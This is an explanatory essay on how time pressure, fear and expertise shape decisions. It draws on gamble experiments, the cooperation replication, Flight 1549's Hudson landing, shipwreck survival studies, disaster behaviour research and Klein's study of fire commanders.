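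Sixteen students then each made 40 choices between gambles, half with a 15-second limit and half with no limit. The odds and payoffs were hidden in boxes on a screen, and the students opened each box by moving the mouse onto it, so the computer could record which boxes they opened and for how long. Under the limit they opened about 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. The evidence that they switched strategy was weaker. They moved towards comparing the gambles one feature at a time, which had worked better under time pressure in the simulation, but the change just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

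On the same scale from 0 to 1, the students' choices scored 0.62 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. Nearly all of that loss came in the first half of the session, and in the second half they did about as well with 15 seconds as with unlimited time. People can therefore adapt to a deadline, but these students needed practice on very similar problems, which most people don't get for emergencies such as escaping from a fire.

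The 15-second limit also differs from the smoke example, in which there is no fixed deadline but the harm from waiting grows. *When time is money* examines choices of that kind, where the payoff shrinks with delay. An even simpler strategy did very well in its simulations. It takes the option that is best on the most important feature and ignores everything else.

A deadline might also change how much risk people accept. Without one, people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble but will often gamble to avoid a sure loss. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011), in *Tempus Fugit*, found that people under time pressure stayed cautious about gains and became cautious about losses too. The 2013 published version, *Tempus fugit*, reports two experiments with the same broad pattern. When a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, hurried people gave more weight to losses but also sought gains more,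 depending on how the experimenters described the gamble. The researchers suggest that people short of time pay more attention to their overall chance of at least breaking even. Experiments with somewhat different designs have had different results, so there is little basis for a general claim that haste makes people either reckless or careful.

### Does haste make people generous?

The best-known claim about time pressure is that it can make people more generous. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, argued that many people cooperate by instinct, because cooperation pays in daily life, and become more selfish when they stop to think. In their experiments, groups of four strangers each received some money and chose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so each person got back only half of their own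 contribution, although the group did best if everyone gave everything. Some people had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least that long. Among the college students who kept to their time limits, those who had to hurry gave about 15 percentage points more of their money.

In the student experiment, about half of the people told to hurry did not answer in time, and the researchers left them out. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, following a plan published beforehand. When they left out everyone who missed the time limits, they also found a large difference of 10.4 points. When they included everyone, the difference was −0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

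Leaving out people who miss the time limit can create a difference like this even if hurrying has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 50%, whatever anyone tells them. Both groups in the experiment then give 60% on average. If the researchers drop the slow people from the hurried group, its average rises to 70%, while the other group stays at 60%, a difference of 10 points. In the replication, 66% of the hurried group missed the limit, but only 7.5% of the other group did.

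Including everyone in the analysis can hide a real effect if most people ignore the instruction, but the instruction did change how long people took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group averaged between 11 and 16 seconds, and the other group between 22 and 34. Roughly halving the time people spent on the decision made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

That does not settle what happens under greater pressure. *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, a 2016 paper, points out that 10 seconds is long enough for some reasoning, and that most of these experiments let people study the instructions for as long as they liked before the clock started. When its researchers put the time limit on the instructions themselves, people cooperated less. But *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that hurried people cooperated more in an experiment where most of them kept to the limit.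 Its researchers describe this as the first such result from a group unconnected with the original team. Any general effect of haste on generosity is probably small, since studies have found effects in both directions and a large replication found an effect close to zero.

### US Airways Flight 1549

In all these experiments, the researchers gave people a fixed set of options. On January 15, 2009, the crew of US Airways Flight 1549 had to work out their own options while losing height. Their Airbus A320 had just taken off from LaGuardia Airport in New York when it hit a flock of geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It never climbed above about 3,060 feet. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *Loss of Thrust in Both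 Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

| Time after the bird strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 seconds | The captain takes the controls |
| 17 seconds | He asks the first officer for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 22 seconds | He reports that they are turning back towards LaGuardia |
| 39 seconds | The first officer starts the checklist |
| 54 seconds | The captain turns down a LaGuardia runway and says they may end up in the Hudson |
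| 2 minutes 17 seconds | He rules out Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, and tells the controller they will be in the Hudson |
| 3 minutes 32 seconds | The aircraft lands on the river |

The crew thought and acted at the same time. The captain flew the aircraft and compared landing places while the first officer tried to restart the engines. The captain was still asking about Teterboro after he first mentioned the river.

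The checklist was an attempt to do the thinking in advance. Airbus had written it for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time, and had not considered one for low altitude. It was three pages long. An early step called for an airspeed of 300 knots, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 after the strike. Other steps required the crew to wait 30 seconds. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds of the three and a half minutes trying to relight engines that were too badly damaged to recover, but no cockpit instrument could show this. The crew got through about a third of the checklist and never reached the part about landing on water.

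Their training had a similar gap. US Airways rehearsed the failure of both engines in a simulator, but the exercise began at 25,000 feet and always ended with at least one engine running again. Preparation still helped in some ways. The first officer had just finished his A320 training and found the right page immediately. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, before reaching that step in the checklist. The NTSB concluded that this preserved the aircraft's electrical power and stall protection, and that the crew would not have reached the step in time by following the list in order. It recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

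### What the simulator runs can show

The investigators also tested whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. Pilots flew 20 attempts in a simulator, starting just before the engines failed, and the investigators discarded five because of bad data or malfunctions. The pilots knew what was about to happen and turned towards an airport at once. They landed successfully in 8 of the 15 remaining runs, including five of seven attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13. One further attempt at that runway, in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, failed. The delay allowed for the time a crew would need to recognize the problem and choose what to do.

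When the results came out, some people wondered whether Sullenberger had made the wrong call. CBS News' *"Miracle on the Hudson" Gets a Second Look* (2010) concluded that he had not, because the simulator pilots did not have to spend time working out what had happened. Their runs show roughly what was possible for someone who already knew, and even then almost half the runs failed.

The single delayed run shows that a pilot who waits 35 seconds can miss the runway, but it gives very little evidence of how often. If four delayed attempts in five would have succeeded, one test would still have had a 20% chance of failing. The run also doesn't show that the delay caused the failure, since two of the seven attempts at the same runway failed without any delay. To measure the effect of waiting, the investigators would have needed many runs at several delays.

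Delay should also matter physically, because an aircraft without thrust is always losing height or speed. Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, calculated the glide paths open to Flight 1549 at four-second intervals, starting when the captain said "birds". If the aircraft could glide 17.25 feet forward for each foot of height it lost, runway 13 was within reach for 28 seconds, and by 32 seconds no runway at LaGuardia was. If it could glide 19 feet, the limit was 36 seconds. After the 35-second delay, reaching a runway would therefore have depended on how well the damaged aircraft could glide, which the crew had no way of knowing. These limits also assume that the computed path, which at 28 seconds required a steep 45-degree turn, was flown without mistakes.

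Sullenberger told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice". If he had then found he could not reach the airport, he would have been low over a densely populated city with nowhere else to land. The river was long, wide and straight ahead, and he was confident he could land on it.

The NTSB concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival. That judgment is reasonable, although the simulator tests did not compare the chances of surviving a river landing and an attempt to reach a runway. The water-landing tests measured whether pilots could touch down at the shallow angle that engineers had assumed when they certified the aircraft for water landings. In 11 of 12 usable runs, the pilots came down more steeply than that, as Sullenberger did.

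He also had trouble holding his intended speed on the final approach, which contributed to a hard landing and fuselage damage. The board's findings, reproduced in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, attribute the difficulty partly to high workload, stress, and having more tasks than he could handle at once.

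## What fear changes in a choice

Sullenberger was under stress, but he also had too many tasks and very little time, so we cannot tell from his flight what fear does by itself. A formal decision problem includes only the options, the odds and the values of the outcomes. Fear is not a separate input, but it can still affect the result by changing any of these three.

### Odds, values and search

The person on the fourth floor puts the chance of fire on the stairs at 0.2 and should leave, since leaving is worth 80 points and waiting 64. Suppose fear raises that estimate to 0.4. Leaving is then worth 60 and waiting 68, so the person waits, although they value every outcome as before. Fear might instead leave the estimate at 0.2 but make the thought of walking into the fire more terrible. If the value of that outcome falls from 0 to −100, leaving is worth 60 and waiting is still worth 64, so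 the person again waits.

An onlooker could not tell these two people apart, but if both learned from a trustworthy source that the chance of fire on the stairs really is 0.2, the first would go down the stairs and the second would stay in the flat. To separate the two effects, researchers have to ask people for their estimates as well as their choices, or tell everyone the odds and see whether frightened people still choose differently.

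Fear can also change how people search for options and information. Feeling the stairwell door before deciding was worth 96 points, if the check was reliable and took no time. A frightened person who never thinks of the door loses 16 points, even if they judge the odds and outcomes calmly.

Fear changes the choice here only if it moves the person's estimate across the threshold of one third. If fear raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.25, the person still leaves, but a smaller rise from 0.3 to 0.35 makes them stay. Researchers can therefore find a reliable average effect of fear on estimates without learning how often fear would change what people do in a fire.

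### Incidental and integral fear

Fear of the smoke is integral, meaning that it is caused by the danger the choice is about. Incidental fear comes from something unrelated, such as a frightening film watched earlier that evening. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (Mayiwar and Björklund, 2021) gives a similar example with anger, in which someone irritated by the morning traffic carries that irritation into a decision about a risky investment. Psychologists usually regard incidental emotion as a source of bias. Integral emotion is harder to dismiss as bias, because it may contain information about the danger.

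Most experiments still use incidental fear, even though it gives people no information about the choice they face, because its effect is easier to isolate. An experimenter can frighten a random half of a group, give everyone the same gamble, and attribute any difference in their choices to the fear. This is much harder with integral fear, because people close enough to a fire to be afraid of it also have different evidence, fewer options and less time than people further away. A difference in their behaviour could come from any of these.

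### Why fear and anger differ

Early research on mood and risk mainly compared good moods with bad ones. In one experiment, people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of the risk of dying from unrelated causes, such as floods and disease. If all unpleasant feelings worked this way, fear and anger would both make people pessimistic.

The psychologists Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, predicted that fear and anger would have opposite effects on how people judge and take risks. They argued that a frightened person feels uncertain and not in control, an angry person feels certain and in control, and each carries that way of judging a situation over to others. As predicted, fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and made cautious choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer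 to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The pattern appeared both in people who were habitually fearful or angry and in people in whom the researchers had induced either emotion.

Habib, Cassotti and colleagues (2015), in *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, tested how the two emotions affect choices about gambles with stated odds. In each round, students received an imaginary sum, such as €50. Some then saw a photograph of a frightened face for three seconds, others saw an angry face, and a control group saw no face. They could then keep part of the money for certain or gamble all of it. On average, the two options were worth the same. Students chose the gamble 25% of the time after frightened faces, 36% with no face and 50% after angry faces. When the researchers described the sure option as losing €30 instead of keeping €20, the differences between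 the groups disappeared.

The students knew the odds, so fear probably did not affect their choices by changing their estimates of the odds. But the evidence is slight, because each group had only about 20 students, none of them could win real money, and the difference between the frightened group and the control group is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that fear increases risk-taking.

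Larger studies have had less success. Mayiwar and Björklund ran three experiments with 1,483 people and registered their predictions in advance. In the first two, they measured how fearful people generally were. More fearful people were more cautious only when they did little "distancing", which means mentally stepping back from a problem, for example by thinking about how small it will seem later. When people did a lot of distancing, the more fearful ones took more risks. In the third experiment, people reflected on something in their lives that currently frightened or angered them, and the researchers found no overall difference in risk-taking between the two groups.

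### Risk as feelings

In Lerner and Keltner's account, fear still affects choice largely through judgment, because the frightened person sees the world as less certain and less controllable. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) proposed that fear can also affect behaviour directly, even when it conflicts with the person's own assessment of the danger. People with phobias often know they have little to fear in the situations they avoid. Many people also fear flying more than driving, although they know that a plane crash is very unlikely.

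The hypothesis depends on a distinction between two kinds of emotion. Anticipated emotions are ones a person expects to feel later, such as regret at having stayed in the flat. Expected utility theory can include these as part of the outcome. Anticipatory emotions are ones the person feels while choosing, such as dread at the thought of the stairs, and the decision table leaves them out.

According to Loewenstein and colleagues, these immediate feelings, unlike a calm assessment, depend heavily on how vividly a person can picture an outcome, how soon it might happen and what the person has been through before, but hardly at all on its probability. Suppose dread takes 20 points off the value of leaving whenever there could be fire on the stairs, however unlikely it is. Leaving is then worth 80 − 20 = 60 points at a probability of 0.2, and the person waits. The probability of fire above which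 the person waits falls from one third to one sixth. The person might estimate the odds accurately and still be unable to make themselves go.

Some of the evidence comes from people who seem to lack such feelings. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, players turned over cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but lost money overall because of occasional large losses, while the other two paid $50 and were safer. Players with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, understood the game and wanted to win, but after a loss they went back to the dangerous decks sooner than other players and often went bankrupt. Healthy players, unlike these patients, began to sweat slightly before drawing from a dangerous deck.

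This suggests that fear can help people choose well, but Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the result depends on how the experimenters arranged the decks. If the frightening decks had paid more in the long run, the patients would have done better than the healthy players. They also acknowledge that the brain damage could have caused the lack of feeling and the poor choices separately.

Their own experiment is weaker. They asked 115 students to imagine finding out that their taxi driver was drunk, with no other transport and five miles to walk. The students thought they would be more worried than the average student (3.7 against 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 5) and more likely to get out. That fits the idea that worry drives the choice, but people may also like to think they are more sensible than average.

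### How large the effect is

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people. The average correlation between fear and caution was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a group is frightened and half of the whole group plays safe, a correlation of 0.22 means that 61% of the frightened people play safe, compared with 39% of the others.

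Many of these results compare anxious people with calmer ones, who may differ in other ways too. The average was 0.15 when experimenters frightened the participants and 0.33 in studies of patients with anxiety disorders. Individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84. At −0.52, the more frightened people took considerably more risks.

Fear had about the same effect on estimates of how likely a bad outcome was (0.17) as on judgments of how bad it would be (0.18). On this evidence, fear affects both the probabilities and the values people assign to outcomes. The analysis did not cover how fear affects the search for options.

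In an emergency, every outcome may be worse than the life the person had an hour earlier, so choices about losses matter most. Researchers often study these by describing the same choice in terms of gains or losses. For example, a company about to lay off 6,000 people can adopt a plan that saves 2,000 jobs, or one with a one-third chance of saving them all. In the loss version, the first plan loses 4,000 jobs and the second has a two-thirds chance of losing all 6,000. The average correlation between fear and caution was 0.23 for choices about gains, but close to zero (−0.05) for choices about losses.

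But the figure for losses comes from only five results, two of them from the same group of people. When Wake and colleagues counted each group once, the average was 0.14. The difference between gains and losses was also not statistically significant. Habib and colleagues' experiment is consistent with a real difference, but there is too little evidence to say that fear has no effect on choices about losses.

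Another meta-analysis, *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), covered 28 experiments and left out studies of naturally anxious people. Different unpleasant emotions had different effects, which partly supports Lerner and Keltner's account. The analysis found no sign that the effect depended on whether the choice was about gains or losses, or on whether real money was at stake, though it attributes this partly to small samples. Wake and colleagues had found a stronger effect with real rewards (0.31) than without them (0.14). But their two largest results, 0.80 and 0.84, came from a single study that used both real rewards and anxious patients, so the patients may account for some of the apparent effect of real rewards.

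In these studies, "taking a risk" usually means choosing the option whose outcomes vary more. For the person on the fourth floor, that option is leaving, which is worth anything from 0 to 100, while waiting is worth between 60 and 80. The experiments therefore suggest that fear would make the person somewhat more likely to stay, but people usually expect fear to make someone run. We can't tell from a gambling task which tendency would be stronger, because running away isn't one of the options.

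### What frightened people notice

Fear can help by making someone start a search. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a theory in which emotions interrupt what a person is doing and direct their attention to something more urgent. Someone absorbed in a book may not wonder where smoke is coming from until they feel alarmed. Fear may also distort the search, since very anxious people tend to notice threats first and to interpret ambiguous signs as threatening, so they might mistake a neighbour's footsteps for those of someone fleeing.

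One experiment tested how threat affects the way people search a known set of options. A computer gave 101 students multiple-choice problems with no time limit, and some of the students worked under the threat of electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options and went through the options less systematically, whether or not they believed they could control the shocks. How students went through the options was related to how often they answered correctly.

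The students in Payne and colleagues' experiment also looked at less information, but they had only 15 seconds. The participants here had no deadline, so the threat itself seems to have shortened their search. A shorter search could hurt someone on the fourth floor, where the best plan is one the person has to think of. *Stress potentiates decision biases* (Yu, 2016) reviews evidence of this kind and proposes that stress generally shifts people from deliberation to quick, effortless rules.

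A narrower search does not always make decisions worse. *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?* describes an experiment in which police officers went through a stressful experience, then decided in a computer simulation whether to shoot armed and unarmed men. Officers whose levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more made fewer errors. This does not prove that the hormone helped, because officers who react strongly to stress may differ in other ways. But the task had only two options, and choosing correctly depended on noticing whether the man was armed. Concentrating on the threat is more useful in that kind of task than in one where the person still has to think of an option.

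### How far a film clip is from danger

The fear in most of these experiments is mild. When Habib and colleagues tested whether their photographs caused fear, people who saw the frightened faces rated their own fear at 3.5 on a ten-point scale, up from 1.4. Among the methods in Wake and colleagues' analysis, film clips had one of the smallest effects on risk-taking, with an average correlation of 0.08, though that average is based on only six results. Someone watching a film also knows that it will end, that they can look away and that nothing in it can hurt them.

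Wake and colleagues found that laboratory studies that frightened people more did not make them noticeably more cautious. This makes it harder to extrapolate from mild fear to terror. Mortal fear might have a similar effect to the fear caused by a film clip, a much larger effect, or a different one altogether.

In *Effect of real-world fear on risky decision-making in medical school-based students*, Wang, Chen and Xiao (2023) used a more frightening situation. They took 60 students onto a glass platform 160 metres up a television tower, and on another day had them watch films of scenery in a laboratory. In one task, the students earned money by inflating a balloon on a screen without knowing when it would burst. Counting only the balloons that did not burst, they pumped about 11 times on the tower and 13 times in the laboratory. In another task, they could see the odds before betting, and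 they staked an average of 50% of their points on the tower and 44% in the laboratory.

On the tower, fear went with more caution when the odds were unknown and less caution when they were known. Wake and colleagues found no such difference across studies, with averages of 0.19 for known odds and 0.18 for unknown ones. The tower made the students happier or more excited as well as more afraid, and excitement might explain the larger bets. Although the height was real, the fear was incidental, because nothing the students did with the balloon could make them fall.

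Escape experiments make danger part of the choice, but the danger is virtual. In *Functional sophistication in human escape*, people gathered fruit in a simulated landscape where a threat might attack them, and they could run to a shelter. They seem to have taken the threat fairly seriously, since they shrieked or squeaked at it without being asked to in 9% of the rounds in one experiment and 19% in the other.

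The researchers tested whether escape is a fixed instinct that runs to completion once triggered. In some rounds a fast attacker kept coming, and in others it turned aside. People who had started to run failed to reach the shelter in 14% of cases in one experiment and 23% in the other when the attacker kept coming, compared with 64% and 37% when it turned aside. Many people evidently changed their plans while running, so people can respond to new information even during a rapid escape. However, the participants knew that they would survive the experiment.

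Fear can also make an animal freeze. Much of the theory comes from research on prey, whose defences change as a predator gets closer. *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* describes three stages, in which the animal is first cautious in a place where a predator might be, then detects one, and finally faces an imminent attack. Mice tend to freeze when a small dark spot moves overhead like a cruising bird, and to run when a dark disc grows larger as if a bird were diving at them. According to *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice*, they freeze more when they have no refuge, which suggests that freezing depends partly on the options available.

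Freezing may save a mouse that a bird has not yet seen, but it does not protect a person from smoke. Someone who freezes on the fourth floor is in effect waiting, and an observer would find it hard to tell them from someone who had decided to stay. Experiments on mice and simulated predators do not measure how often people freeze in real fires.

### The Titanic and the Lusitania

Shipwrecks provide evidence about people whose lives really were in danger. In *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms* (2010), the economists Frey, Savage and Torgler compared two shipwrecks to find out whether fear and haste together make people selfish. The *Titanic* took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink in 1912, and 1,517 people died. The *Lusitania* sank in 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in 1915, and 1,198 died. Both ships had too few usable lifeboat places, and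 their passengers were broadly similar.

On the *Titanic*, 70% of the women and children survived but only 20% of the men. On the *Lusitania*, women had no such advantage, and the people most likely to survive were men and women aged 16 to 35. Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* reports that first-class passengers did best on the *Titanic* and worst on the *Lusitania*. Frey and colleagues concluded that the time each ship took to sink explained the difference. In the first minutes, they argued, the impulse to flee dominates, and people return to social rules such as "women and children first" only if the ship stays afloat long enough.

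The argument is plausible, but two ships cannot establish it, because any other difference between them could also explain the result. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) therefore uses records of 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. The main analysis leaves out the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania*, because the theory came from those two ships. In the other 16 disasters, 17.9% of the women and 34.6% of the men survived.

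Women were clearly more likely than men to survive on only two of the 18 ships, the *Titanic* and HMS *Birkenhead*, a British ship that ran aground off South Africa in 1852. They were clearly less likely to survive on 11. Crew members were about 19 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers.

To test the effect of time, Elinder and Erixson classed a sinking as quick if it took less than 30 minutes on a ship of average size, and adjusted that limit for the number of people on board. If haste makes men abandon the rule, women should have done worse, relative to men, on the ships that sank quickly. Instead, women's disadvantage was slightly smaller on those ships, by between half a percentage point and three points depending on the analysis, a difference that chance could easily explain. The *Birkenhead* is a direct counterexample to the theory, because it sank quickly and women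 still survived at a higher rate than men.

This result is good evidence against a large and general effect of time, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The main analysis compares six quick sinkings with ten slow ones, and the survival gap between men and women on any one ship also depends on the weather, the crew and how badly the ship was leaning.

The captain's orders may have mattered more than the time available. The captains of five of the 18 ships, including the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania*, ordered that women and children should go first. In the most complete analysis of the other 16 ships, such an order improved women's chances relative to men's by about 10 percentage points, although a simpler analysis found almost no effect. The order was not enough to ensure that women and children went first on the *Lusitania*. On the *Titanic*, officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed,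 so the men there may have let women go first as much because of enforcement as out of principle.

Elinder and Erixson sum up their findings as "every man for himself", but survival rates are only indirect evidence of how people behaved. Even if nobody had helped or hindered anyone else, men might have survived more often, because they were on average stronger and better able to swim, and early in the period women's clothes were heavy and restrictive. Elinder and Erixson accept that a small disadvantage for women would be ambiguous, but argue that the large one they found shows that men rarely put women first. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not mean that people ignored everyone else. Passengers travelling in groups were less likely to survive than those travelling alone, possibly because they waited for one another.

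### Panic and evacuation

Systematic research on disasters began in the United States in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when the military paid universities to study how civilians behave under stress. According to *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster*, military officials assumed that people would panic and turn aggressive. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, a 2026 study of an evacuation drill, calls widespread panic and selfishness persistent myths that news reports reinforce and that then end up in emergency plans.

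Studies of particular emergencies have found that people still follow many ordinary social rules. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a review of this research, cites a deadly crush at a Who concert, in which men tried to help women more often than women tried to help men. In the fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, elderly and infirm people received more help than the able-bodied. The review also reports that people stay with family and friends and help them, even when this increases their own danger.

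These findings conflict with the shipwreck data less than they seem to. Men at a concert can try to help women without women surviving more often, and a passenger who ignores strangers may still go back for a brother. The two kinds of evidence also have different weaknesses. Survival records cover the dead as well as the living but contain little about what anyone did. Interviews give much more detail about behavior, but only from survivors, who may be more willing to say they helped someone than that they pushed past someone.

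There is also evidence of cooperation after disasters. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* summarizes research in which people evacuated after Hurricane Katrina still cooperated a good deal in experimental games. Observers of the same disaster found that helping was by far the most common response, despite news reports of mass lawlessness. A meta-analysis of 16 papers found that people more affected by war cooperated more in such games than people less affected. But these people were no longer in immediate danger, so their behaviour does not show what they would have done in the first few minutes.

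Rules that people still follow when afraid can also settle which of the two neighbours on the fourth floor should take the narrow stairs first, which the payoffs alone could not. If both expect the older or weaker person to go first, they can avoid blocking each other without discussing it. This works only if each trusts the other to follow the rule, and someone who believes that frightened people always rush for the exit has no reason to expect the neighbour to hold back.

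## How experienced people act without comparing options

A fire commander sent to the building would have little more time than the person on the fourth floor, but would already have seen hundreds of fires. In 1985 the US Army hired a small research company to find out how such people decide. The researchers expected commanders to compare only two options because they would be too rushed to consider more, but the commanders usually said they had considered just one (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*).

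### The fireground study

The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, who all had at least 12 years' experience and averaged 23. Each officer described a difficult or unusual incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back through it, asking what the officer had seen at each point, what else they could have done and why they had acted as they did. The 32 incidents the officers described were 29 fires, two rescues and one gas leak.

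The researchers identified 156 decision points in these accounts, moments when someone could have acted differently. The officers took less than a minute to decide at 78% of them. At 61%, someone's life was in danger or the fire was about to get out of control. The table shows how the officers decided what to do, with one unusual fire at an oil pumping station counted separately.

| | Pumping station | All other incidents | Total |
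|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized a typical situation and its typical action | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Compared options side by side | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Officers compared options at under 12% of the decision points, and recognized a typical situation at over 80%. When they did compare, they usually chose based on a single consideration, such as safety. One commander who had to get a firefighter into an attic chose a ladder over what remained of the burned staircase because the ladder was safer.

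The officers seldom recognized a situation by remembering a particular fire. The researchers found only three cases, including one in which a commander saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, the officers' experiences seemed to have merged into a general idea of a type of fire, such as a house fire.

The pumping station fire was different because the crews, who came from six small towns, had never seen anything like it. A huge oil tank had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter. The crews argued over what to do, and the fire burned for a week. They succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and could immediately see what to do. This suggests that recognition depends on experience, but the crews also had more time than usual and made many decisions as a group, which could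 have led them to compare more options anyway.

Other studies give clearer evidence about experience. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) describes a study in which less experienced city fire commanders compared options more often than experienced ones. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen themselves followed 17 very experienced commanders managing a large forest fire. These commanders relied mainly on recognition to decide how to fight it, but they usually compared options on organizational matters, such as negotiating for resources.

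### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and his colleagues used the interviews to develop a model of what they called a recognition-primed decision, in which a person acts on the first workable option that a familiar pattern brings to mind, without comparing it with others. First, cues such as the colour of the smoke make the situation look familiar. Once the commander recognizes the situation, he or she knows which other cues to watch, what to expect next, what goals are realistic and what people typically do. In the simplest case, the commander then just takes that typical action.

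An incident in the study's appendix shows what happens when expectations fail. A captain led his crew into a smoky house, saw flames in a back room and sprayed them with water. Normally the room would have cooled, but it stayed extremely hot and was strangely quiet. The captain did not know what was wrong but ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water did not fit together as they usually do.

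If the captain had drawn up a decision table, he would probably have left out a basement fire, because it had not occurred to him. From experience, he still sensed that he was missing something about the fire, and that was enough for him to get the crew out. But he lost track of his crew. The appendix reports that he stayed behind to look for a man he had already sent outside, and had to jump from a window when the floor gave way.

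According to the model, commanders who are unsure whether an action will work imagine carrying it out. They adopt it if they see no serious problem, adjust it if they can fix the problem, and otherwise drop it and consider the next one. In another incident, a commander took less than a minute to decide how to rescue a semi-conscious woman lying face down across the metal supports of a road sign, high above a highway. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would be dangerous. A second standard device had the same problem, and the other ways he thought of using it were too complicated to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These fasten from behind, so he ordered one.

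Sullenberger also ruled out landing places one after another on Flight 1549. Elimination by aspects, the strategy that did well under time pressure in Payne and colleagues' simulation, is different because it starts with a list of options. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. Klein and colleagues point out that he did not explain how people find a workable option without generating many. In their account, the first option an experienced person thinks of is usually reasonable.

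Research on chess supports this. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes studies in which grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider the best ones. By one estimate, a chess master can recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns.

In the smoke table, the result can depend on which option comes to mind first. Suppose the person on the fourth floor accepts anything worth at least 60 points. If they think of leaving first, they leave and get 80 points, and comparing it with waiting would only have taken time. If they think of waiting first, they wait and get 64, although a comparison would have gained them 16 points. They are also unlikely to think of feeling the stairwell door before deciding, because they already have an acceptable option.

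The first option that seems workable may also fail. The ladder belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through it. She survived because a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realized afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope, but firefighters no longer thought of ropes as rescue equipment.

### What the interviews cannot show

The officers were describing events from memory, and 11 of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years earlier. The floor collapse in the captain's account had happened ten years earlier. People can also be wrong about how they reached a decision, and an officer who instantly rejected a second option might not remember thinking of it.

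Klein and colleagues tried to guard against officers telling them what they wanted to hear. They asked first about rules, reasons and rival options, and the officers still insisted that they had not considered any other options. The researchers had also asked for difficult incidents, in which they would expect more deliberation than usual. These precautions are reasonable, but they only reduce the problem of memory. The researchers also did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. They describe their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

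The result also depends on how the researchers counted decisions. Officers often could not name any alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have tried, or suggested something themselves. If this produced a second option, they counted the moment as a decision point. According to the paper's discussion section, the officers themselves identified more than one option at only 28 of the 156 points, and compared options at 16 of those, slightly fewer than in the paper's table. Officers who had several options in mind therefore compared them more than half the time, so the study is stronger evidence that experienced commanders rarely think of a second option than that they avoid comparing the options they do think of.

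The study also did not measure whether the officers chose well, a limitation often shared by later work in the same tradition. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, explains that researchers in his field study tasks with no agreed right answer and treat what experts do as the standard. This helps show how experts work, but not whether another method would have done worse. He reports that the model, in which people decide by recognition, accounts for between 50% and 95% of decisions in studies of groups such as tank platoon leaders and design engineers, but these percentages don't measure how often the decisions were right.

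### Officers in Aegis command centres

The US Navy took an interest in this research after one of its cruisers, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an airliner in 1988. The *Vincennes* had the Aegis system, which combines radar with missiles and can follow many aircraft at once. The captain and senior officers direct the ship's defence from the combat information center. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, studied how such officers make decisions. Klein reports that in real encounters with aircraft the officers relied mainly on recognition and compared options less than 5% of the time.

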